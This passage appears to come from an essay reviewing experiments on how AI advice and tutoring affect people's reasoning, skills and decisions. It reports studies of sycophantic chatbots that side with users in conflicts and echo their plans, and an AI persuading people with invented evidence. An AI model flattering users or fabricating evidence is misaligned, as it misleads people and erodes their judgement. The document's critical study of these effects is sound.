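Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to bring up the loan before the birthday or afterwards. A tutor could give people with this problem a strong or weak reason, either for waiting or for speaking up sooner, chosen at random. A strong reason to wait might be that her brother is about to sign a contract and will soon know what he can afford. A weak one might be that important conversations go better in spring. If practice with the tutor has improved people's reasoning, the strong reasons should sway them in both directions and the weak ones hardly at all. If all four reasons are equally persuasive, people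 are just following the tutor.

Moral advice does badly on a simple version of this check. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analysed the answers of 1,269 people who had read advice about the footbridge problem before judging it. Some read advice to push the man and others read advice not to. Half the versions included an argument and half gave only the recommendation. Among people who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, these were the percentages who said it was right to push him:

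| Version of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a large effect in both directions, and adding an argument made no measurable difference. The results were similar when the advice came from an unnamed "moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues suspect that people were glad to have someone settle a painful question for them. However, the arguments were only a few sentences long, and philosophers still disagree about the footbridge problem. People might pay more attention to arguments about their own lives.

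The conspiracy dialogues do better, since most of their effect disappears when the AI can't use evidence. But invented evidence for a theory worked about as well as accurate evidence against it. People were responding to what looked like good reasons, which most of them couldn't check during the conversation.

The humility trial included no such check. The researchers could easily have shown both groups good and bad objections to an opinion each participant held, and recorded which objections changed their minds. A person who gives in to the bad ones has become easier to sway, whatever they score on the questionnaire.

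Better reasoning should also carry over to new cases that the person judges without the AI. These cases have to include some where the person's first reaction is right. In the hypothetical example below, someone judges ten new claims, five true and five false.

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking to the AI | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| After becoming more suspicious of everything | 2 | 1 | 1 |
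| After learning to judge evidence better | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A test with only false claims would give the last two rows the same score, although the suspicious person has also stopped believing things that are true. This matters for the conspiracy experiments, where the effects did spread to theories that nobody had discussed. The AI shifted people's general attitude to conspiracy theories, so that they believed other theories less after it argued against one and more after it argued for one.

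*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tests more directly whether people learn to judge for themselves. Over four weeks, people judged whether items were genuine or fake, both alone and in conversation with an AI. With the AI, their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. Their accuracy on new items, which they judged alone before each conversation, did not change significantly over the four weeks. The AI's explanations corrected people's mistakes but seem to have taught no lasting skill.

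By the fourth week, people's accuracy when judging new items on their own right after the conversations had fallen by 15.3 percentage points, mainly because they missed more of the fakes. They may have become less careful because they were used to the AI checking things for them. The effect was probably temporary, since they had no clear trouble judging items alone at the start of a session.

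## Experiments that take the AI away

Researchers can test for dependence on an AI in an afternoon. They randomly assign some people to do a set of tasks with an AI and the rest to do the same tasks alone. Then everyone takes the same final test without the AI. Bastani and colleagues did this with Turkish maths students, and several newer experiments have done it with adults who weren't taking a course.

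### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu led the Maryland trial) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, people solved fraction problems that gradually got harder, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. About half had GPT-5 in a panel beside the problem. The researchers had given it each solution in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right result. After 11 or 12 problems the panel disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. The session took about 15 minutes.

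The third experiment used pairs of short texts that disagreed on questions such as whether video-game contests are a sport. People had to choose how one text's author would reply to the other, which is a small exercise in taking someone else's viewpoint. They did five of these with the AI available and three without it.

People could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results on the final three problems.

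| | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Effect size | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

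The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the no-AI group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of 191, so more of the weaker people stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took first without AI. The effect on scores shrank from 0.45 to 0.20, and 0.20 is the better estimate for fractions.

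How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Another 27 per cent said they had mainly asked for hints or explanations. They solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like people who never had the AI.

People chose what to ask for, so these groups may have differed from the start. Their scores on the first short test were similar, but that test had only three easy problems. The few who ignored the AI solved 89 per cent of the final problems, far more than the no-AI group, which suggests they were better at fractions or keener to begin with. The randomised comparison gives a safer estimate. If the AI harmed only the 61 per cent who asked for answers, the overall gap of 6 points means they lost about 10 points on average.

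### Lost skill or lost patience?

The researchers marked skipped problems as wrong, so extra skipping could explain up to about half of the gap in scores in each experiment. Some of the rest must come from missed practice. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem. Most people without AI had worked it out a few minutes earlier, while many in the AI group had only copied the answer. So these results fit the Bjorks' view that people remember what they produce themselves, but they don't show that anyone lost an ability.

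Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the skipping. People who have watched an AI solve problems in seconds may find a two-minute problem unreasonably slow. They also get less chance to find out what they can manage alone, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. A simpler possibility is that losing the AI irritated people. The no-AI groups in the second and third experiments also lost a panel, but it held only worked examples or general tips, which nobody would miss much. Pay didn't depend on the score, so people who had lost the AI had little reason to carry on without it. They might try harder when something was at stake. Ruth can't skip the meeting where her colleague takes credit for her project, but she could give up by saying nothing.

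A later experiment with 704 adults in Britain, also using fractions, found no clear harm from having an AI (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Against Deskilling*). On a final test without AI, people who had practised with an ordinary assistant scored 62 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who had practised alone. The assistant explained the method first and gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked, which fewer than 40 per cent of people ever did. Having to ask may have protected the others. But with about 140 people in each of these two groups, the comparison could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed a loss of 0.2.

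### A week later and six weeks later

Both sets of experiments tested people within minutes, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and half had to use books, articles and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, he invited them back without saying why and gave them a 20-question test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent right and the others 68.5 per cent, an effect size of 0.68.

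This is a large difference after six weeks, but the study has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. Each student had prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so scores probably also depended on what students learned from each other's talks. There was also no test straight after the talks, so the ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place. Barcaui draws curves in which they forget faster, but assumes that both groups started at 100 per cent.

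The students who used ChatGPT studied less, averaging 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. Many students use ChatGPT to save time, so the 11-point gap may be more realistic. But the 6.5-point gap is the better guide to whether an hour with ChatGPT teaches less than an hour with a book.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave all students the same time limit and found the opposite. The 210 students, at Middlebury College in Vermont, had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. One group was allowed to use ChatGPT, and about 69 per cent of them did. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed to use it scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the rest. A week later, they scored 0.27 standard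 deviations higher on a longer test with new questions.

Students in this experiment mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things. They spent as long on the task as the others, but less of that time drafting and more of it reading and looking things up. Correct answers also earned them tickets in a cash lottery. The AI users in Barcaui's study finished sooner instead, which probably explains much of the difference between the results. Ruth could learn more from an evening spent questioning a chatbot about how family loans go wrong than from an evening alone. She would learn much less if the chatbot gave her a finished message in two minutes and she spent the evening watching television.

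The Middlebury result is also uncertain. Students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often during the first test, for example by looking things up, which could have raised their scores. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.27 standard deviations either way before any adjustment for students' backgrounds. The benefit may also have gone to students with high grades, who needed it least. Their gain grew over the following week, while the gain among students with low grades fell from 0.40 standard deviations to 0.03.

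### Judging the news alone

None of these tests required much judgement. The four-week study of real and fake news items described earlier required more. Accuracy dropped after conversations with the study's AI and seemed to recover between sessions, but the evidence for a full recovery is weak. Accuracy at the start of a session, when people hadn't used the AI for two weeks, fell by 6.8 percentage points over the four weeks. The true change could be anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so some of the loss may have lasted.

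The study had no control group. All 67 people in the analysis had used the AI, so nobody knows how people would have done after judging news alone for four weeks. Participants might also have become careless by the end of a third 40-minute session. Another 38 people dropped out or failed attention checks.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* also compares different kinds of conversation. The researchers told the AI to persuade people of the right answer, but it sometimes asked guiding questions too. People whose conversations included such questions tended to spot slightly fewer fakes while talking to the AI (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance) and more afterwards (0.29). This pattern fits the case for Socratic tutoring. But people who were asked how confident they felt tended to do worse afterwards (−0.42), which counts against teaching calibration that way. Both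 findings are weak, because the researchers looked at 21 styles and didn't assign them at random.

### Do people notice?

Eighteen of the 67 people in the news study at first doubted the AI and later came to trust it, often saying that it was teaching them to spot fakes. But the group's accuracy without the AI had not improved. People who believe they are learning have no reason to change how they use the AI, so it matters whether they can judge their own performance.

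Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Everyone had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, they got about 13 right, 3 more than people in an earlier study who had no AI, but they thought they had got about 17 right. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

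Without AI, the people who do worst on such tests usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Perhaps everyone saw equally fluent answers, so weaker people had no sign that they were struggling and stronger people had no reason to feel more confident than the rest.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a second study of 452 people, half of whom worked without AI. The results were similar even though the researchers offered extra money for accurate self-assessment, so people weren't just boasting.

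These experiments never tested people without the AI. People estimated the score they had earned with ChatGPT, and they could have overestimated it while knowing they would do worse alone. The size of the error is also out of date, because a current model would solve nearly all of these problems, so someone who copied its answers and guessed 17 would underestimate their score.

In two of the withdrawal experiments, researchers asked participants more directly about their unassisted ability, and the results are less worrying. Maier and colleagues had people predict their scores on the coming test without AI, and the groups did not differ significantly in how accurate their predictions were. The researchers had told everyone in advance that the test would be unaided, which may have kept people realistic. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed AI rated their own knowledge no higher than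 the others did, although they scored better.

However, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people became more confident in their own judgements when an AI sounded confident in its own, and stayed more confident after the AI was taken away. A chatbot that never sounds unsure could likewise leave Ruth more certain about her brother's motives without her knowing anything more about them.

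### Showing people what they hand over

People can get around an AI that refuses to give answers by switching it off or opening another one. Maier and colleagues instead left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. All their participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without AI.

Some people got feedback after each practice problem on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding next time. A small chart showed how much of the work they had done themselves. The feedback included no advice on how much help to ask for. Other people got points for effort: 10 for a correct answer without help or with general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group got both the feedback and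 the points.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

People in the two feedback groups combined scored between 5 and 6 points higher than people who had the AI without feedback, an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations. The feedback didn't stop people from asking for a first answer, but it made them less likely to ask again. After taking one answer, people with feedback took the next one in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for people without feedback.

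The evidence for better test scores is weak. The researchers decided in advance to test only for an improvement, which makes it easier to reach the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The result would have just missed that threshold in an ordinary test, which also checks for harm.

It is also unclear why the feedback would help so much. It reduced requests for complete answers by 5 percentage points, or less than half an answer per person over nine problems. People who asked for more answers scored lower, but even if their requests caused all of that difference, the reduction would explain only about half of the improvement. The feedback may also have made people pay closer attention to the problems they did themselves, or the result may be partly luck.

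People with points asked for less help of every kind, including the useful kind, found the work more tiring than people with feedback did, and scored no better on the test.

Even with feedback, people did no better than those who had practised alone, as with GPT Tutor in Turkey. Liu and colleagues expect remedies that rely on the user, including Socratic tutors, to be only "band-aids", because users will always be tempted to hand over the work. They think companies should train AI to support users' long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. Users would then not need willpower, but the AI would sometimes decide, against their wishes, that they should do the work themselves.

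This kind of feedback would be easy to add to a chatbot that people use for personal matters. After writing Ruth's third message to her brother, the chatbot could mention that she had decided what to ask for each time, while the chatbot had chosen the tone and when to send the message. It could then offer to look at a draft she writes herself next time. Nobody has tested this, and the chatbot might urge Ruth to practise her wording when her real weakness is reading her brother's mood.

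### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues fear that the small losses they measured build up over years of daily use, too slowly for anyone to notice until they are hard to reverse. Their mechanism could produce this buildup. If each use of the AI makes unaided effort feel a little more tiresome, people will turn to the AI sooner next time, which makes the effort feel even more tiresome.

But these losses can't keep adding up. If every 15-minute session with an AI permanently lowered performance by 0.2 standard deviations, ten sessions would lower it by 2, and the average user would do worse than about 98 per cent of non-users. A loss that large is implausible, so most of the effect must fade or level off, as it seems to have done in the news study. A much smaller lasting loss could still matter, but none of these experiments could detect one.

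The best-known study of supposed long-term harm doesn't settle whether AI causes it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, while people wrote essays with and without an AI assistant. The researchers describe a growing "cognitive debt", but Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. Lower brain activity would also be unsurprising while an AI does the writing, and a recording made then can't show how well the person will think a year later.

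Evidence from the workplace is more worrying. Maier and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After months of working with an AI that helps to find growths, the doctors found fewer growths without it than they had before. They already had the skill, so a lack of practice as beginners can't explain the decline. But the study was observational, and the doctors' patients or workload may have changed over the same months.

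A better experiment would last months and test people twice after taking the AI away, on the first day and again two or three weeks later. If people did badly on the first test but normally on the second, they were annoyed or out of the habit. If they did badly on both, they had lost some skill. The comparison group would have to go without AI for the whole experiment, which gets harder to arrange every year, now that more than a billion people use it.

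The Bjorks' theory of memory suggests that any lasting loss may also depend on age, but nobody has run an experiment of this kind on teenagers' judgement.

### If the AI is always there

Many people would reply that none of this matters, because the AI isn't going away. Hardly anyone minds that calculators have made people worse at long division. On this view, a test without AI takes away a tool that people will have in practice, so it doesn't measure how well they will do.

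Liu and colleagues answer that even skills a machine can take over may help people learn others. A child who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra, even if she has a device that can do fractions for her. This is a good argument about children, but it is weaker for a 50-year-old who finished with algebra long ago and only wants to halve a recipe.

The reply fails in more cases for judgement. Some decisions leave no time to ask an AI. If Ruth's brother brings up the loan at the party, she has to answer while he is looking at her. An earpiece that whispers advice might one day solve that problem, but she may not want her brother to find out about it.

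A harder problem is that an AI's advice depends on what the user tells it. Anyone can type numbers into a calculator, but a chatbot advising Ruth needs to be told that her brother's business nearly closed last winter, and she will mention it only if she realises that it matters. Someone who has stopped asking herself what she might be missing will give the AI a one-sided story and get one-sided advice. Ruth also has to recognise that a decision needs thought before she can ask anyone about it. So her own judgement could limit how well she does even with an excellent AI.

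Withdrawal experiments can't test this, because they compare people when nobody has help. Researchers could add a final step in which everyone gets the AI, including those who had worked alone. The task in that step should require people to decide what to tell the AI, as Ruth does. If people who had relied on the AI earlier did as well as the others, the calculator comparison would hold for that kind of problem. If they did worse, they would have lost something they need even when the AI is always there.

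## Experiments on people who ask AI for advice

Few experiments measure the decisions people make with an AI's help, or how those decisions turn out. The closest ones have people ask an AI for advice, then record what they do with money, what they intend to do about a quarrel, or how they feel some weeks later. The AI is an adviser rather than a tutor, and nobody tested afterwards what people could do without it. But the results show how far an AI can influence a decision, and that users' opinions of the AI are weak evidence of whether that influence was good.

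### Three quarters said they followed the advice

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. It randomly assigned them to nine groups (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). People in eight of the groups discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the AI's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included personal details such as the user's age and questionnaire answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies.

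Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The AI also gave suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5 per cent of that group said they had followed them. Among those who had discussed a problem, giving the AI personal details raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, but the other two features made no clear difference.

The researchers relied on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice, and some people would have done the same thing anyway. If a chatbot tells Ruth to phone her brother before the party and she had half planned to, she can truthfully say she followed its advice. The high figure for hobbies also suggests that people readily say they followed advice.

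People followed advice about equally often whether it was trivial or consequential, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't become more careful when more is at stake. That would be a failure of judgement if the advice was equally good in both cases. But an AI may give more cautious advice about serious problems, such as to see a doctor, which it is sensible to follow. The trial didn't measure whether people followed good advice more often than bad advice, which would be a better test of their judgement. Participants received little bad advice, because a second AI model checked every reply and blocked any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

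### What well-being can say about wisdom

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep, physical symptoms and work into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups scored about the same (a difference of −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04). The share of people whose symptoms of depression and anxiety got worse was similar in every group.

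People who followed the advice felt better afterwards than people who didn't. But this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so the content of the personal advice probably wasn't the reason. People with the energy to act on a suggestion may already be starting to feel better.

Well-being is a useful outcome because it doesn't depend on what users think of the AI. If chatbots regularly led people to much better decisions about their jobs and marriages, those people's lives should eventually improve, and a large enough trial would detect it. But one decision rarely changes how well someone sleeps three weeks later. The hobby group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether asking an AI is better than asking a friend or asking nobody.

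A wise decision can also make someone feel worse for a while. Ruth may be miserable and not speak to her brother for three weeks after raising the loan honestly, even if they are closer a year later. She may enjoy the party if she says nothing, but then resent him for a decade. A well-being score also covers only the person who fills in the questionnaire. Wisdom as defined earlier includes decent aims, so the effect on her brother counts too. Researchers could learn more by asking both of them a year later how they settled the matter and whether they think it was fair.

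### Dividing £97 with a charity

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines advice about donations, which are easier to record than the results of a family quarrel. The team, which did not run the fractions experiment, entered people in a lottery for £97. Before the draw, each person decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The analysis covers 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

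| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Chats in which the adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Chats in which the adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |

People rated the AI as much more rational than the human advisers (an effect size of 0.98) and much more trustworthy (0.92), and they found its advice much more convincing (0.91). But the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The amount people planned to give before the chat explained about two thirds of the variation in what they gave.

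The human advisers were strangers who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. So the ratings show that people prefer a thorough AI to a stranger who types a few sentences, but they might not prefer it to a relative who knows their finances.

The trial also doesn't rule out that the AI had some influence. About 140 people made each kind of decision, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about £8. The people who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than those who talked to nobody, but the true difference could be anywhere from roughly £10 less to £1 more. People who had an adviser also had to state a plan before the chat, which may have made them more inclined to stick to it.

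We can't tell from the amounts donated whose judgement was better, because no particular amount is the wise one. But the results show that someone can find an adviser far more convincing and still donate about the same amount.

The AI's behaviour may explain part of this. When the researchers gave the same model the decision without a user to talk to, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested almost exactly what the human advisers did. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adjusted to each user's point of view. Ruth may likewise mistake a well-written version of her own opinion on the loan for an outside one.

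In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. In about a quarter of them, the model told both people that they were not in the wrong. Sometimes neither person is in the wrong, but the rate rose to 63 per cent when the researchers instructed the model to put agreement first.

### When the AI takes the user's side

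The best-known evidence that such agreement does harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). In two of its experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where most observers thought the person in their position had behaved badly, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that behavior. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with an AI told to approve or disapprove of what they had done. The table shows how much the approving replies changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with the disapproving ones.

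| Experiment | People | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smaller when the conflict was real, probably because people knew more about it than the AI did and had already made up their minds. In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent of people apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. Neither a machine-like tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI protected people from the effect.

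People also rated the approving replies as better, trusted the AI more after reading them, and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that some called the approving AI "objective" or "honest". The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and considering other points of view is one of the main habits of wise reasoning.

### Compared with whom, and with what?

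The same paper reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Maier and colleagues object that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people like to argue. One set included only posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The *Science* paper reports similar results with paid online raters in place of Reddit users. The donation chats are a fairer comparison, because the AI and the humans had the same task and similar instructions, and the AI still affirmed people's plans far more often. However, the humans in those chats were strangers, and friends might affirm people's plans more often than strangers do.

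This objection affects only the claim that AI flatters more than people do. The three experiments compared two kinds of AI reply, so their results don't depend on how Reddit users respond. A bigger problem is that both kinds of reply took a side, so some of the gap may have come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic rather than the approving one making them less so. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

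Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral AI, by having a second model remove approving language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral AI. The questions differ from those in the *Science* paper, but the result suggests that agreement does less damage than the comparison with a critical AI implies.

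Being willing to apologise isn't always wise either. Apologising made sense in the imagined conflicts, where most observers blamed the participant, but in the live chats nobody knew who was right. Ruth lent $6,000 and hasn't been repaid, so an AI that left her feeling guilty and ready to apologise would not have improved her judgement.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In it, 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to share with a stranger, or how much tax someone owes. They first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision.

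The ordinary AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for people's first inclination than against it. Even so, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to widen. On problems with a correct answer, people also got 0.12 standard deviations closer to it. With the more sycophantic AI, the gap was about the same as with no AI.

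A flattering adviser can therefore still be useful if it also supplies facts and a few opposing arguments. People may also discount some of the flattery, and the gap shrank more among those who used AI at least weekly. But the gain in accuracy was measured minutes after the chat, on answers people gave with the AI's help. People also became more confident that they had chosen well, even on questions of taste or values, where nobody could check.

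One important difference from Ruth's problem is that the researchers wrote a neutral description of each decision for the AI, whereas Ruth's chatbot would have only her side of the story.

### After days or weeks of advice

A single conversation may matter less than a habit of asking AI for advice. In the longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects chosen because uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

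People who had the sycophantic AI ended with almost the same intellectual humility as people who had the neutral one, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. That is somewhat reassuring, but humility questionnaires poorly predict how people behave in an argument. The people with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with them. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. If that continued for years, Ruth might have fewer conversations with people who know her brother and can tell her she is being unfair.

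AI products increasingly remember their users, which could strengthen such effects. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. The results cover the 992 people who completed all five days and passed basic attention checks.

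Most of the changes had little to do with personalisation. In all three groups, people came to see the AI as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made no difference to their confidence in handling problems themselves, or to how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the AI in a final test.

People who used the version that remembered nothing or the one that remembered past chats became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while those who used the questionnaire version stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but this is a guess. The study also had no group without an AI, so some of the changes may come from answering the same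 questions repeatedly.

People's ratings of the AI adviser rose even though it wasn't designed to teach them anything, so rising ratings for an AI tutor wouldn't show that its users were learning.

### Why users' approval is a poor guide

A questioning tutor would probably get worse ratings than these advisers. In the three-week experiment, people found the challenging AI less helpful than the sycophantic one, felt less understood by it and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

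Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer, this version ended up right 82 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the ordinary version. But participants rated their satisfaction with it at 3.8 out of 5, against 4.4 for the ordinary version, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. They were also more likely to end up less sure of their opinions, which would be an improvement for someone who was overconfident.

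In another of their experiments, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of these versions. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between versions, though the emails were easy and an AI marked them. A company relying on satisfaction scores would still have dropped the accurate version.

More flattery doesn't always make people like a chatbot more. Naveed and Fain made two versions more sycophantic than the ordinary one, and neither got better ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered their extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Companies may therefore have little reason to make chatbots more flattering than they already are, and just as little reason to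 make them more demanding.

Some of the dislike may be about tone, which designers can change. In the *Science* experiments, a warm reply and a machine-like one had similar effects on people's judgement, so a tutor could probably disagree with Ruth kindly without losing its effect. Warnings seem less promising. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to an AI about real conflicts. A label saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make up.

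A company could test whether its tutor improves judgement by trying it on both sides of the same dispute. Half the participants would play Ruth and half her brother, each with that person's private facts, and everyone would propose a settlement after a session with the tutor. If the tutor helps people see past their own side, the two groups' proposals should be closer together than those of people who played the same roles without a tutor. One side would need to be plainly right in some of the disputes, because otherwise a tutor could pass the test by teaching everyone to split the difference.

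## Surveys and records of everyday use

Surveys and usage records cover what people choose to do with AI at work, at university and at home. In experiments, researchers choose the tasks, and few experiments last longer than a month or two. But the people in surveys and usage records weren't assigned to use AI at random. If heavy users think less carefully, AI may be the cause, or people who were already careless may be more likely to use it.

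### A survey that found less critical thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain, recruited through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. People who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores. The correlation is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next, with no explanation for the difference.

Gerlich drew partly on Halpern's test, which uses everyday scenarios, but the full questionnaire, printed in the appendix, has none. All eight critical-thinking questions ask people to rate themselves, for example on how confident they are that they can tell fake news from real news.

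Four of the eight questions are about AI. Someone who avoids chatbots because she distrusts them will readily agree that she questions the assumptions behind their answers. Her distrust then makes her count as both a light user and a critical thinker, which would produce a negative correlation even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. But another non-user might answer that she never questions what AI tools tell her, simply because she doesn't use them, so it is hard to know how much these questions distort the result.

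Gerlich concludes that AI weakens critical thinking largely by encouraging cognitive offloading. But the five questions about offloading are about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices. One is whether technology has made it faster to find information, which most people could agree with whatever their habits.

In Gerlich's regression, which considered several answers together, people who used AI more still had lower scores, but people who relied on it more for *decisions* had higher ones. Opposite results like these often appear when two questions measure nearly the same thing, so neither result is safe to interpret on its own.

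In September 2025 the journal published a *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) because one table had duplicated another. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected. But the new table still has the same figures for education as the other table, although one is supposed to show critical-thinking scores and the other how often people do things like read books or debate. Gerlich also cites the critical-thinking table as evidence that AI use matters, but that table has no row for AI use.

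Several interviewees worried that they were losing the ability to think for themselves. They may be right, but people can misjudge their own thinking, as some seemed to in the four-week news study.

### How a strong correlation can arise without any harm

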